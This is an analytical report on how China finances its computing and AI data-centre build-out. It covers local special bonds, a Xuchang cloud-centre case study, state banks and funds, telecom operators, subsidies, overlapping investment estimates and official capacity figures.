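Local governments have their own way to raise money, special bonds, which they are supposed to repay from the income of the projects the bonds finance. Beijing introduced these bonds in 2015 to give local governments a legal way to borrow for construction (Cheng, 2025, *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System*). The finance ministry sets a quota each year. A city proposes a project with a plan to show that income will cover the debt, and the province sells the bonds and passes the money to the city. The national quota for 2026 is 4.4 trillion yuan ($647 billion), although local governments will use part of it to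 replace hidden debts and pay overdue bills to companies.

Until late 2024, cities could spend special-purpose bond money on only 11 types of infrastructure. The State Council then opened it to any project outside a "negative list", according to Trivium China's *Local governments get more flexibility over SPBs* (2025). The list bars projects with no financial return. It also bars government offices, vanity projects and theme parks, and cities may not use bond money for wages, running costs or interest, according to Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024). A city can therefore borrow to buy computers but must fund engineers and electricity from other sources.

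The requirement for a return affects what kind of centre a city proposes. A centre that rents racks to a telecoms company would meet it, but one that gives university laboratories free computing would not. But officials judge the return from a forecast, years before anyone knows whether the centre will find tenants.

The 2024 reform also made projects easier to start. Cheng reports that cities may now count bond money as project capital for some infrastructure that serves new industries. Project capital is the owner's own stake, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Borrowing part of that stake lets a city with little cash launch a project, but leaves it with less protection if the project earns less than expected.

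### One centre from start to finish

Xuchang, a city in the central province of Henan, lies outside the eight national hubs. Xuchang Finance Bureau (2025) published the financing plan for the city's 610 million yuan ($90 million) "edge cloud computing centre". A district planning office approved the project in 2023, and construction was due to run from July 2024 to June 2025.

The sponsor is Xuchang Shitou Digital Economy Industry Group, founded in 2021. It belongs to the city's investment group, which the finance bureau wholly owns. The company is to own, build and operate the centre under the supervision of the city's office for government services and big data.

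Debt covers 83 percent of the cost. Special bonds supply 384.6 million yuan, the state-owned Postal Savings Bank lends 120 million, and the company puts in 105.4 million of its own. Henan sold most of the bonds in three batches between July and September 2024, with 15-year terms and interest rates between 2.17 and 2.48 percent. The remaining 26.6 million yuan came from bonds that the province had sold in 2018 and 2020 for other uses and reassigned to the centre. The bank charges about 4 percent. At that rate, the city would have paid about 6 million yuan ($0.9 million) more in first-year interest on the bond money.

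The plan counts 20 million yuan of the bond money as project capital. This raises capital from 17.3 to 20.6 percent of the total, just above the 20 percent that Chinese rules usually require. But a few paragraphs later, the same document states that none of the bond money will serve as capital.

Xuchang's centre is an ordinary cloud facility with a small section for AI. The city's money buys 600 racks, about 7,500 servers and a four-storey building assembled from containers. Cloud services are the largest item, at 439.6 million yuan, or 72 percent of the cost. Only 11.5 million yuan ($1.7 million) of that goes on 20 GPU cloud hosts, so the part of the project suited to AI makes up less than 2 percent of the total. Each rack supplies 8 kilowatts. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus draws, that is enough to power about five accelerators, fewer than the eight that commonly share one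 server.

The company forecasts rent of 2.98 billion yuan ($438 million) over 14 years, 78 percent of it from cloud services and the rest from racks. Before running costs, that is 4.7 times the 633 million yuan of principal and interest due on the bonds and the loan, and the centre would take in more than a third of its construction cost every year. This is very optimistic for a city of this size, particularly as the servers will probably need replacing twice in that time. The company's market analysis relies largely on national figures, such as 34.6 percent growth in the data centre market in 2021, which are weak evidence of demand in Xuchang.

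The centre is intended for public services, medical imaging, city administration and state-owned firms. The company has begun to work with China Mobile and is considering subletting the racks to telecoms operators to recover its cash quickly. It also hopes to attract Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as tenants. If China Mobile rents the racks, one state-owned company will be paying another, and the centre can meet its forecast before any private customer has used it.

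To repay the bonds, the company hands the project's income to the finance bureau, which passes the debt payments up to the province. If the company or its supervising office doesn't deliver the money, the finance authorities can cut related budget funds to pay the bondholders. The bank relies on what remains after the bond payments, and then on the company's other income and saleable assets, because the company may not pledge anything that the bonds paid for.

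The city has to repay 23.7 million yuan of the reassigned money in September 2025, when the 2018 bond matures, only three months after the planned opening. About 70 percent of the bond principal falls due after the tenth year, when the original servers will be long out of date.

The contractor, the chip maker and the tenants who actually signed leases are not identified. The company wants to use Chinese technology, which narrows the choice of chips but doesn't settle it. The budget lists the cloud services under "other costs" rather than equipment, so it isn't clear whether the city is buying machines or a supplier's service. The plan dates from April 2025, before the centre was due to open.

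### State banks and investment trusts

Policy banks are state-owned lenders that raise money mainly by selling bonds and lend it for government goals. They also supply project capital through funds officially called "new policy-based financial instruments", which Dagong International puts at 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) for 2026. If a project needs 20 percent capital, each yuan from a policy bank lets the owner borrow four more elsewhere. Like the treasury bonds, these funds finance many kinds of project besides computing.

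Commercial state banks lend directly, as in Xuchang. Paul Triolo wrote in DigiChina's forum that in March 2026 these banks were raising their lending to technology firms, and that some aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan ($534 billion) by the end of 2025. Most of these borrowers probably have nothing to do with clusters, but a company that rents out accelerators could use such a loan to buy them.

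Hanso's list of investors in the hubs includes five banks, among them China Construction Bank and the Agricultural Bank of China. The list doesn't establish that these banks lend to the hubs, because banks also run large data centres for their own accounts and payments, and Hanso's table doesn't distinguish banks that build their own from banks that finance someone else's.

Bank loans have to be repaid sooner than bonds. Xuchang must repay a tenth of its loan every year from the second year, while repayment of the new bonds starts only in the sixth. The more a project depends on bank loans, the more it needs tenants from the start, which favours leasing whole racks to one large customer over gradually signing up small firms.

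Once a data centre is finished, its owner can sell it to an infrastructure investment trust. Investors buy units in the trust and receive the rent, and the owner can spend the proceeds on the next building. Two trusts that hold data centres of the private companies GDS and Range Intelligent began trading in China in August 2025. State money enters such a trust only when state-owned insurers, banks or funds buy units. The centre must also have tenants who already pay rent, so this route can't raise money for an empty one.

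### State investment funds

An investment fund buys shares in a company. The company owes no interest and has no repayment date, and the fund profits only if it later sells the shares for more than it paid.

The best-known state fund for AI is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan ($8.8 billion). According to Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), the ministries of industry and finance set it up to fund early-stage projects. It is controlled by the third phase of the state chip fund, known as the "Big Fund", and by an investment firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Huanqiu identifies the firm as Guozhitou (Shanghai).

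*China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) reports that the third Big Fund, which invests in chips, had raised $47.5 billion by May 2024. The AI fund draws on that money, so adding the two funds' totals counts some of it twice. Much of the public discussion nevertheless treats the funds as separate commitments.

The fund may invest in computing power, data, algorithms and applications, and particularly in robots, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Benzinga. It could buy into a company that builds or rents out clusters. But its focus on early-stage projects suits start-ups better, because a fund profits from companies that gain value, while most of the cost of a large cluster is hardware that depreciates quickly.

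English reports sometimes confuse it with a much larger "state venture capital guidance fund", which the NDRC's chairman, Zheng Shanjie, announced in 2025 and which is meant to raise $138 billion. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* describes the larger fund, though AI is only one of the technologies it will support. In a guidance fund the government puts in part of the capital to attract other investors, so not all of the $138 billion will be public money.

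Local funds are smaller, but their link to computing is easier to see. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, set up a guidance fund of 2 billion yuan ($294 million) and has paid out 1.085 billion of it, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu in a feature on the city's computing industry.

Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* estimates that central and local government venture funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries over a decade, drawing on tax revenue, land sales and contributions from state-owned partners. Private venture capital is concentrated on the rich coast, while the government funds also operate in poorer regions, often under local management. Local officials have good reason to invest at home, which may help explain why small inland cities have computing projects that private investors would have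 placed elsewhere.

The same research finds that government funds tend to back firms that have produced less software, and that these firms grow faster after the investment. The faster growth is a good sign for the funds, though some of it may come simply from having the money.

### State operators and city companies

The three state operators can pay for clusters from their own income and loans, and can invest in many provinces at once. Hanso lists them in seven of the eight hubs. Under the draft plan that Bloomberg describes, they would also run most of the new national data centres.

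Managers at the state-owned telecom operators decide on individual sites, guided by national plans. An operator doesn't have to show that each centre will repay a particular bond. It can cover the losses of a half-empty western site for years with profits from its mobile business, so it is better suited than a city to funding large or early projects. This also makes the cost of failure harder to see, because it is spread across lower profits for the operator and lower dividends for the state and for private shareholders in the listed subsidiaries.

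City and provincial governments own companies too. Many set up "urban investment" companies to build roads, housing and industrial parks, and some of these have moved into computing. Wen and Wang (2025), in *算力风暴* ("computing storm"), a study for the rating agency Dagong, describe three cases:

- Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, owns a construction company that set up a computing subsidiary in August 2024. By March 2025 the subsidiary had switched on a cluster of about a thousand cards.
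- Jinan's city investment group built a centre of 1,000P in 2023, the first single AI cluster in Shandong to reach 1 EFLOPS.
- Yunnan's transport group, which builds and runs roads, worked with Huawei on a main data centre, a backup centre and 35 small sites, largely for its own business.

The first phase of Longgang's project cost about 488 million yuan ($72 million) for 2,000P, or 244,000 yuan per P, and the full project is to provide 10,000P for about 2.2 billion yuan ($324 million). If the equipment lasts five years, the first phase has to bring in nearly 100 million yuan a year to recover its cost, before electricity, staff and interest. The subsidiary plans to earn this by building to order for large customers, selling long contracts wholesale to smaller ones and charging others by use.

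Wen and Wang argue that such companies avoid blind expansion because they know what local industry needs. They cite construction and plans but give no figures for rent or occupancy, and Dagong, as a rating agency, earns fees from the issuers it rates. In the same month, CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of what AI computing centres contribute, singled out centres led by local governments or state-owned platforms as having the most room for improvement. CAICT's criticism is more persuasive than Dagong's praise because CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes these centres.

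Some public builders fall outside these categories. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, companies and towns, oversees a 2.3 billion yuan ($338 million) centre in Shuanghe, 50 kilometres from Kazakhstan. Hanso gives the centre's planned capacity as 5,000P, or 460,000 yuan per P, about twice Longgang's price. The difference could come from the cost of the building and power supply, or from measuring capacity at a different numerical precision.

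### Power, land and tax

Governments also lower the cost of running a centre, mainly the cost of electricity. Jiujiang pays rewards for power use and has applied for lower tariffs and for direct connections to renewable plants, like the dedicated solar lines at Zhongwei. National rules give priority to computing facilities, green fuels and other new industries when several users share such a line, according to *算电协同*, Dagong International's study of coordinating computing with power supply. Data centres in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, get more than 86 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, and *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, a feature on the city, ranks their power costs among the lowest in the country.

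Cheap power isn't always green. In Jiujiang, thermal stations produced 88 percent of the electricity that the city's larger firms generated in 2025 (27.2 of 30.8 billion kilowatt-hours), although Zhang and Xu write of a green track for computing.

Xuchang's 600 racks would use about 42 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load, so a discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save 4.2 million yuan ($0.6 million). That is less than the city saves through cheap bond interest, and the saving falls in proportion to the share of racks that are empty. A cash reward comes out of the city's budget, but the cost of a lower tariff is harder to trace because the grid company or its other customers may pay for it.

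Cheap land makes little difference to a project like Xuchang's, which budgets 1.86 million yuan for its site, 0.3 percent of the total. It would matter more near Beijing or Shanghai. Tax relief can be worth more, but only to centres that make a profit. Companies that qualify as high-technology enterprises pay 15 percent tax on their profits instead of the standard 25, and firms in encouraged industries in western China can get the same rate.

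### Computing vouchers

With a computing voucher, the government pays part of a firm's bill for rented computing, and the firm does not repay it. The firm applies to the city or province and rents from an approved supplier.

Shanghai's subsidy for training large models covers 10 percent of the rent for computing power. At that rate, Hangzhou's budget of 50 million yuan a year would support 500 million yuan of rentals, but at 50 percent it would support only 100 million. A limit per firm matters just as much, because without one a single company training a large model could use up the whole budget.

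Yuzhong, a central district of Chongqing, supports both users and suppliers of computing power. Its trial policy for the computing industry, *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (Yuzhong District Government, 2025), offers a subsidy to companies, universities and research institutes that use officially recognised public computing platforms. Companies that invest in capacity can get a one-off grant of up to 2 million yuan ($294,000), which officials set after weighing the investment, jobs, revenue, customers and capacity. The district can also add 10 percent, up to 1 million yuan, to national or city grants for research on computing technology, and give up to 200,000 yuan to Chinese-made computing projects that have national honours or pilot tasks.

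These supply grants are capped at 2 million yuan, which would cover 0.4 percent of the cost of Longgang's first phase. That is too little to decide whether a company builds a cluster, though it may influence which district the company registers in.

The condition that customers use recognised platforms matters more. It gives those platforms an advantage over cheaper suppliers that the authorities haven't recognised, and a city that owns a platform can fill its own machines this way. Shanghai offers start-ups a wider choice. A "computing supermarket" in its Mosu Space AI district brings together 16 suppliers and offers new companies packages of computing, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. With that many suppliers, a subsidy is more likely to reach the customer. Where capacity is scarce or one supplier dominates, the supplier can raise its price and keep part of the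 voucher's value.

Xiao Jingjia, who heads the policy and planning division of Hubei's data bureau, told a conference in Wuhan in November 2026 that the province's voucher applications came mainly from chip design, healthcare, technological innovation, and animation and other creative work, United Daily News reported. Xiao didn't give amounts, but the list suggests that vouchers mostly help specialised firms with occasional large jobs, such as simulating a chip or rendering a film.

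### How financing shapes the clusters

Locally funded clusters tend to be limited in size by what a city can spend. CAICT estimates that training a large general model takes an advanced cluster of 10,000 cards with capacity in the EFLOPS range. A centre of a few hundred P is enough to fine-tune or run models of up to roughly ten billion parameters. Jinan's 1,000P and Longgang's first 2,000P are more than enough for that work but small for training a large general model. At Longgang's price, 10,000P would cost more than Jiujiang's entire guidance fund. A wealthy Shenzhen district can plan for that expense, but most cities would need money from the operators or the central government.

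Local governments also tend to fund sites in their own areas, which conflicts with the national aim of concentrating large sites in the hubs. In July 2024 the NDRC and other agencies tried to correct this with *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data centres, which gives the hubs priority for new large centres. It also rules out, in principle, new large projects in cities where data centres have been open for more than a year and less than half of the rack space is in use. The rule still allows small local facilities such as Xuchang's "edge" centre. Because it counts filled racks, a city can also meet the threshold with machines that are switched on but do very little.

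Bond finance pushes cities towards capacity they can rent by the rack or by the hour, because they must price it in advance. This is one reason Xuchang's plan contains so much general cloud capacity and so little for AI. Demand for storage, databases and government systems is fairly easy to predict, whereas nobody in 2024 could have forecast what an hour on an accelerator would cost in 2038.

Officials are also under pressure to spend quickly. Under Xuchang's plan, the city's departments must spend the bond money faster and get construction visibly under way, and in July 2026 Jiang asked for similar early progress on all six national networks. A city that rushes to buy accelerators may still be repaying the bonds when its competitors have newer accelerators.

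## How much is being spent, and how much of it is state money?

The most widely quoted figures for China's computing build-out range from 2 trillion to 5 trillion yuan ($294–735 billion). All are plans or estimates for the years to 2030, and each covers a different set of projects. What companies have already spent is easier to trace. Based on that spending, private technology firms, rather than the state, appear to have paid for most of the computing capacity that China's largest investors added in 2026.

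### Four sums that overlap

The 2 trillion yuan figure comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who in June 2026 described a draft plan by the NDRC and other agencies. The money would pay for data centres and faster links between them over five years, with at least 80 percent of the technology from Chinese suppliers. The figure excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. The same sources gave a total of at least 5 trillion yuan if the project also includes work on the power grid. The grid work would therefore account for at least 3 trillion yuan, and new power lines can serve homes and factories as well as data centres. Avcioglu (2026), writing for Turkey's Anadolu news agency, noted that neither the NDRC nor the Ministry of Finance had announced such a plan.

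On 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, gave the figure of 4 trillion yuan for new direct investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030. The newspaper National Business Daily reported that he attributed the estimate to unnamed "relevant institutions". Xinhua's English report, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), leaves out this attribution, which makes an outside estimate look like an official forecast. At the same press conference, Jiang mentioned about 5 trillion yuan for underground pipelines, a sum unrelated to Bloomberg's 5 trillion.

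China is to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030 under a five-year plan for the telecoms sector from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, an article on a Hangzhou government website. The plan covers mobile base stations and broadband as well as computing.

| Sum for about five years | Yearly average | Who stated it | What it covers | How firm it is |
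|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Bloomberg's unnamed sources, June 2026 | Data centres and links, mostly under state operators, without private firms' own spending | Draft in early discussion |
| At least 5 trillion yuan ($735 billion) | 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion) | The same sources | The 2 trillion above plus the power grid | Draft in early discussion |
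| 4 trillion yuan ($588 billion) | 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) | NDRC, quoting unnamed institutions, July 2026 | New direct investment in the computing network, mostly by enterprises | Estimate |
| 3.8 trillion yuan ($559 billion) | 760 billion yuan ($112 billion) | MIIT, September 2026 | All information infrastructure, including telecoms | Figure in an official plan |

These sums overlap, so their total of 14.8 trillion yuan is meaningless. Suppose China Mobile builds a centre in Inner Mongolia for 10 billion yuan. If the draft plan goes ahead, that cost would probably be part of the plan's 2 trillion yuan, and therefore also of the 5 trillion. It would count towards the NDRC's 4 trillion as direct investment in the computing network, and it could count towards MIIT's 3.8 trillion as information infrastructure. The total could therefore include the same 10 billion yuan four times. If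 Alibaba built the centre instead, the cost would fall under the NDRC's estimate but not under the draft plan.

Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't work either. MIIT's category sounds wider than the NDRC's, but its total is smaller, so it can't include all of the NDRC's 4 trillion. MIIT may be counting mainly spending by the telecoms companies it regulates and leaving out much of what cloud companies build.

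Some Chinese reports use still larger figures, but these cover more than spending on clusters. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported an NDRC forecast of more than 7 trillion yuan ($1 trillion) for 2026 alone, but this covers all six national networks and related fields, including water and logistics. NetEase's *10万亿级大棋局* (2026), an article from Shanghai Securities News, cites an estimate that the 4 trillion yuan of investment will generate 12–16 trillion ($1.8–2.4 trillion) of output across the whole supply chain. Output of this kind normally counts the price of a chip twice, once when the chipmaker sells it and again as part of the price of the finished server.

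According to the same article, Bank of China and its partners have promised the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan ($44 billion) in financial support over the five years. If an operator borrows some of that money to build a centre, the loan funds the investment and doesn't add to it.

### Public bonds and the western hubs

The central government's bond money sets a rough limit on what the draft plan could cost without new borrowing. For 2026 the NDRC approved 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) for 1,417 major projects, including a final batch of 193.5 billion from ultra-long special treasury bonds, China Media Group reported through the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The fields it named include transport, water, higher education, forestry, and scientific and technological innovation, but not computing, though some computing may come under innovation. The draft plan would average 400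 billion yuan a year, half the amount approved for all those projects. If state debt provides most of that, the government will have to borrow more or cut back on other projects.

Local government bonds are a much larger pool of money. By 24 November 2026, local governments had sold about 4.13 trillion yuan ($607 billion) of new special bonds, 93 percent of the year's quota, according to National Business Daily. United Daily News's *中國前2月地方政府發債逾10兆* reported that early in the year most of the project money went to city and industrial-park infrastructure, housing, transport, social services, land and water works. A computing centre could come under industrial parks, but would be a small part of that spending.

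In October the Ministry of Finance allowed another 250 billion yuan ($37 billion) of special bonds for the six networks and other key projects, which can include water mains as well as computing. *财政部5500亿限额落地 算力+重点工程双主线加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese investor site CFi, mentions computing in its headline but does not give computing's share of the money.

One percent of the 4.4 trillion yuan bond quota is 44 billion yuan ($6.5 billion). To raise that much, about 114 cities would each have to sell as many bonds as Xuchang did for its cloud centre, and Xuchang spent very little of the money on AI. Local bonds could therefore be the main source of finance for many small centres and still pay for only a small part of national investment.

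Figures for Eastern Data, Western Computing mix public and company money. The often-quoted 43.5 billion yuan ($6.4 billion) of direct investment in the hubs covers only the period to mid-2024. The pace has probably risen sharply since then. Guizhou, one of the eight hubs, received more than 22 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) of investment in computing facilities in 2025, according to 24 Chasa's *Китайската „цифрова долина” отчита скок в изчислителната мощност през 2025 г*, which relays a Xinhua report. That is about half the earlier total for all eight hubs. Part of the increase may come from a wider definition, because Guizhou's figure covers investment from any source.

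The largest figures for the hubs are often the values of contracts. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, signed contracts for seven data centre projects and four hardware factories in 2026, with an estimated total investment of more than 200 billion yuan ($29 billion), Shanghai Securities News reported. ByteDance is among the investors. Companies usually spend such sums over several years and can scale a project back if customers don't come, so the 200 billion yuan is a poor measure of spending in Zhongwei in 2026, and especially of state spending.

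Even for a finished project, the quoted cost may leave out the chips, which can be the most expensive part. In October 2026 a state construction company completed two buildings at China Mobile's centre in Hohhot under a contract worth 2.7 billion yuan ($0.4 billion), the technology site ITHome reported. The buildings can supply 120 megawatts to computing equipment, enough for about 80,000 accelerators at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus draws. At $25,000 each, those accelerators would cost 13.6 billion yuan ($2 billion), five times as much as the construction contract. Chinese chips may cost less or draw different amounts of power, but the cost of the buildings can't be treated as the cost of a full cluster.

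### The state operators

China Mobile has been moving money from its phone network to computing. It planned capital spending of 136.6 billion yuan ($20 billion) for 2026, 9.5 percent less than in 2025, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported in March. The company planned to spend 62.4 percent more on its computing network and 20.3 percent less on communications. One of its executives said computing and networks would make up more than 37 percent of the total, or about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion).

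China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) on the computing network in the first half of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to Shanghai Securities News. China Unicom's computing investment grew by more than 80 percent and China Telecom's by more than 97 percent. Growth rates like these can make the increases look larger than they are. China Mobile's half-year spending rose by less than 7 billion yuan ($1 billion), from about 9 billion yuan.

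If China Mobile spends at the same rate in the second half, its total for 2026 will be about 31 billion yuan ($4.6 billion). If it spends its full budget for computing and networks, the total could reach 51 billion. Given planned growth of 62.4 percent, the upper figure implies about 31 billion yuan for 2025. If China Telecom and China Unicom each spend as much as China Mobile, the three together will invest 90–150 billion yuan ($13–22 billion) in 2026. The other two may well spend less, since China Mobile is the largest. A safe range for all three therefore runs from 31 billion yuan, the lower estimate for China Mobile alone, to about 150 billion.

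China Mobile has announced a much larger figure for 2027, 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) of computing investment. Its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, gave the figure at a conference in Guangzhou in November, National Business Daily reported. Eastmoney's *2027年中国移动计划算力投资逾1000亿元* (2026) puts it at "over" 100 billion, out of total purchases of more than 500 billion yuan. Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) calls the 500 billion "investment" instead. "Purchases" seems more accurate, because 500 billion is 3.7 times the company's capital budget for 2026 and includes at least 100 billion yuan for phones and other devices, many of which China Mobile presumably resells to customers.

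The 100 billion yuan for computing may therefore include costs that accountants wouldn't treat as capital spending, such as rented capacity. If all of it is capital spending, China Mobile will at least double its computing investment within a year.

Chen also said that China Mobile would have seven computing parks of about a gigawatt each, counting those it will start in 2027. At Colossus's power use per chip, a gigawatt is enough for about 670,000 chips. At $25,000 per chip, filling one park would cost about 113 billion yuan ($17 billion), more than the company plans to spend on all its computing in 2027. The parks will probably fill up over many years, so their planned power supply doesn't measure how much money has already been committed to chips.

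### Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance

Private companies spend on a different scale. Tencent's capital spending rose to 52.8 billion yuan ($7.8 billion) in the second quarter of 2026. In the third it reached 81.4 billion ($12 billion), slightly more than in the whole of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. In May, analysts had expected 90–100 billion yuan for the full year, according to United Daily News's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元*, less than Tencent went on to spend in the second and third quarters combined.

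Tencent also paid suppliers in advance for computing. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* reports that the company's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, and would have been 16.9 billion yuan without these prepayments. The prepayments were therefore about 86 billion yuan ($12.6 billion), more than the quarter's capital spending. Tencent recorded them under operating cash flow, so its capital spending alone understates how much it is paying for computing. But adding the prepayments to the suppliers' own investment would count some of the money twice, because a supplier can use Tencent's cash to buy the machines.

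Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan ($19 billion) in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. It invested nearly 68 billion yuan ($10 billion) more in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion ($7.4 billion) in the third. Over the eighteen months, this comes to about 244 billion yuan, 64 percent of the 380 billion ($56 billion) that Alibaba had promised to invest in AI and cloud computing over three years. Some of the 244 billion will have gone to other parts of the business.

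Alibaba may not keep up this spending. In September 2026 it announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032 (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). Two months later its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term computing targets and total investment because governments were changing their rules on computing (Rao, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Wu still expected spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

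ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably spends the most, but the evidence for its budget is weaker because the company isn't listed and both public figures come from unnamed sources. In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had increased its 2026 budget by at least a quarter. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, citing that report, says the budget for AI infrastructure rose from 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) to more than 200 billion ($29 billion).

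The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the title is in Singapore dollars) reports that the company was discussing up to US$70 billion, according to Bloomberg's sources, one of whom gave a range of 400–500 billion yuan. This figure covers all capital spending, which may explain part of the gap, and the sources stressed that ByteDance revises its budget at least every quarter. At the upper figure, one private company would invest more in a year than the draft state plan's annual average.

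Some of this money is spent outside China. ByteDance's projects abroad include a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. Some of it also covers higher prices rather than additional capacity. Alibaba gave more expensive chip components as one reason for its increase, and Feng's sources mentioned memory prices in ByteDance's case. BOFIT reports that the value of China's chip imports rose by 58 percent in the first seven months of 2026 while the volume rose by about 8 percent, which implies that the average price rose by about 46 percent. Some of that reflects a shift to more advanced chips, but a company that spent 50 percent more in 2026 didn't necessarily get 50 percent more computing power.

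The private firms are well ahead of the state operators, even if only half of the firms' spending went into AI computing in China. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 252 billion yuan ($37 billion) in the second and third quarters of 2026. Adding the lower figure for ByteDance brings the total to 452 billion yuan ($66 billion), which excludes Tencent's and Alibaba's spending in the other two quarters. Half of that total is 226 billion yuan, compared with at most 150 billion for the three state operators.

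If Tencent and Alibaba spend at their recent pace for a full year and ByteDance spends 500 billion yuan, private spending would rise to about 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion). The NDRC's average of 800 billion a year falls within this range of 452 billion to 1 trillion, so the 4 trillion estimate is plausible even without a large new state programme.

### The state's share

Enterprises include state-owned companies, such as China Mobile and the city company that built Xuchang's centre, so Jiang's remark that enterprises will provide most of the 4 trillion yuan doesn't show how much of it is private. State-owned companies could pay a tenth of the total or half of it.

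The state-funded share of spending can be roughly estimated for each meaning of "state-funded", using the NDRC's average of 800 billion yuan a year as the total. Money from budgets and government bonds comes to 11–84 billion yuan ($1.6–12 billion), or about 1 to 10 percent of the total. This assumes that computing receives 0.25 to 1 percent of new local special bonds (11–44 billion yuan) and 0 to 5 percent of the money for the NDRC's list of major projects (up to 40 billion yuan). Both percentage ranges are guesses, kept low because computing doesn't appear among the main published uses of either kind of money.

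Adding the state operators' 31–150 billion yuan raises the share to between 5 and 30 percent. This range leaves out other state-owned companies that build with bank loans or their own cash, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The share would also rise if the other operators followed China Mobile's plan for 2027. Three operators investing 100 billion yuan each would alone account for 38 percent of the yearly average.

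Subsidies for customers hardly change the result. If a hundred cities each spent as much on these subsidies as Hangzhou, the total would be 5 billion yuan ($0.7 billion), or 0.6 percent. Cheap electricity is worth more to a busy centre than most of these subsidies, but part of the discount reflects the lower cost of power in the west, so not all of it is public money.

The draft plan would considerably change the public share of investment. Its sources said that state debt and state investment funds would "mainly" pay for it. If that means 60 to 80 percent of the 2 trillion yuan, the state would put in 1.2–1.6 trillion. That would be 30 to 40 percent of all investment if the 4 trillion estimate already includes the plan, or 20 to 27 percent of a 6 trillion total if it doesn't. Counting the whole plan as state money, including the operators' own contributions, would raise the share to a half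 in the first case and a third in the second.

| Meaning of "state-funded" | Share at 2026 rates | Share if the draft plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets, government bonds and, under the draft plan, state funds | About 1–10 percent | About 20–40 percent |
| The above plus investment by state-owned companies | About 5–30 percent | About 33–50 percent |
| Subsidies for customers | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent |
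| Anything that belongs to an official plan | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The bottom row includes private projects such as ByteDance's centre in Zhongwei. If "state-funded" covers only money from the government and state-owned companies, the state was probably a minority investor in 2026. It may invest as much as private companies by 2030, but only if the government adopts something like the draft plan and private spending doesn't grow much faster than the NDRC's figure implies.

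The widest gaps in the evidence concern public money. Jiang did not say how the 4 trillion yuan was divided between state and private companies, or between chips, buildings and cables. The only figure for the extra bonds of October 2026 is a total covering all six networks and other key projects. Researchers could add up spending project by project from financing plans like Xuchang's, but they would have to read the equipment lists as well as the titles to see how much of the money goes to AI.

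## What has been built, and what do the official capacity figures measure?

By the end of September 2026, China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, more than three times as much as in June 2025. Han Xia, a senior member of MIIT's telecoms technology committee, gave the figure at a conference in Wuhan, United Daily News reported. The total includes private data centres as well as public ones, so it doesn't show how much the state has built. MIIT changed how it measures capacity in early 2025, so figures from before then aren't comparable. The clusters that state bodies own or sponsor seem to be a small part of the total. The largest one that officials have described, in Zhengzhou, has somewhere between 60,000 and 100,000 Chinese-made cards.

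### The official series and the target for 2030

Senior officials of MIIT and the National Data Administration usually announce the capacity figures in speeches or at press conferences. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) reported the figure for June 2025, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported the figure for March 2026. Two of the figures, for the end of 2025 and for June 2026, are given with a numerical precision of 16 bits. Huanqiu relayed the first from the National Data Administration's annual report, and Xinhua reported the second.

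| Date | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Stated precision | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | None | |
| March 2025 | 748 | None | Not comparable |
| June 2025 | 788 | None | 5% |
| September 2025 | About 1,054 (calculated from the growth rate for September 2026) | None | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 16 bits | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | None | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16 bits | 16% |
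| September 2026 | 2,592 | None | 19% |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | None | |

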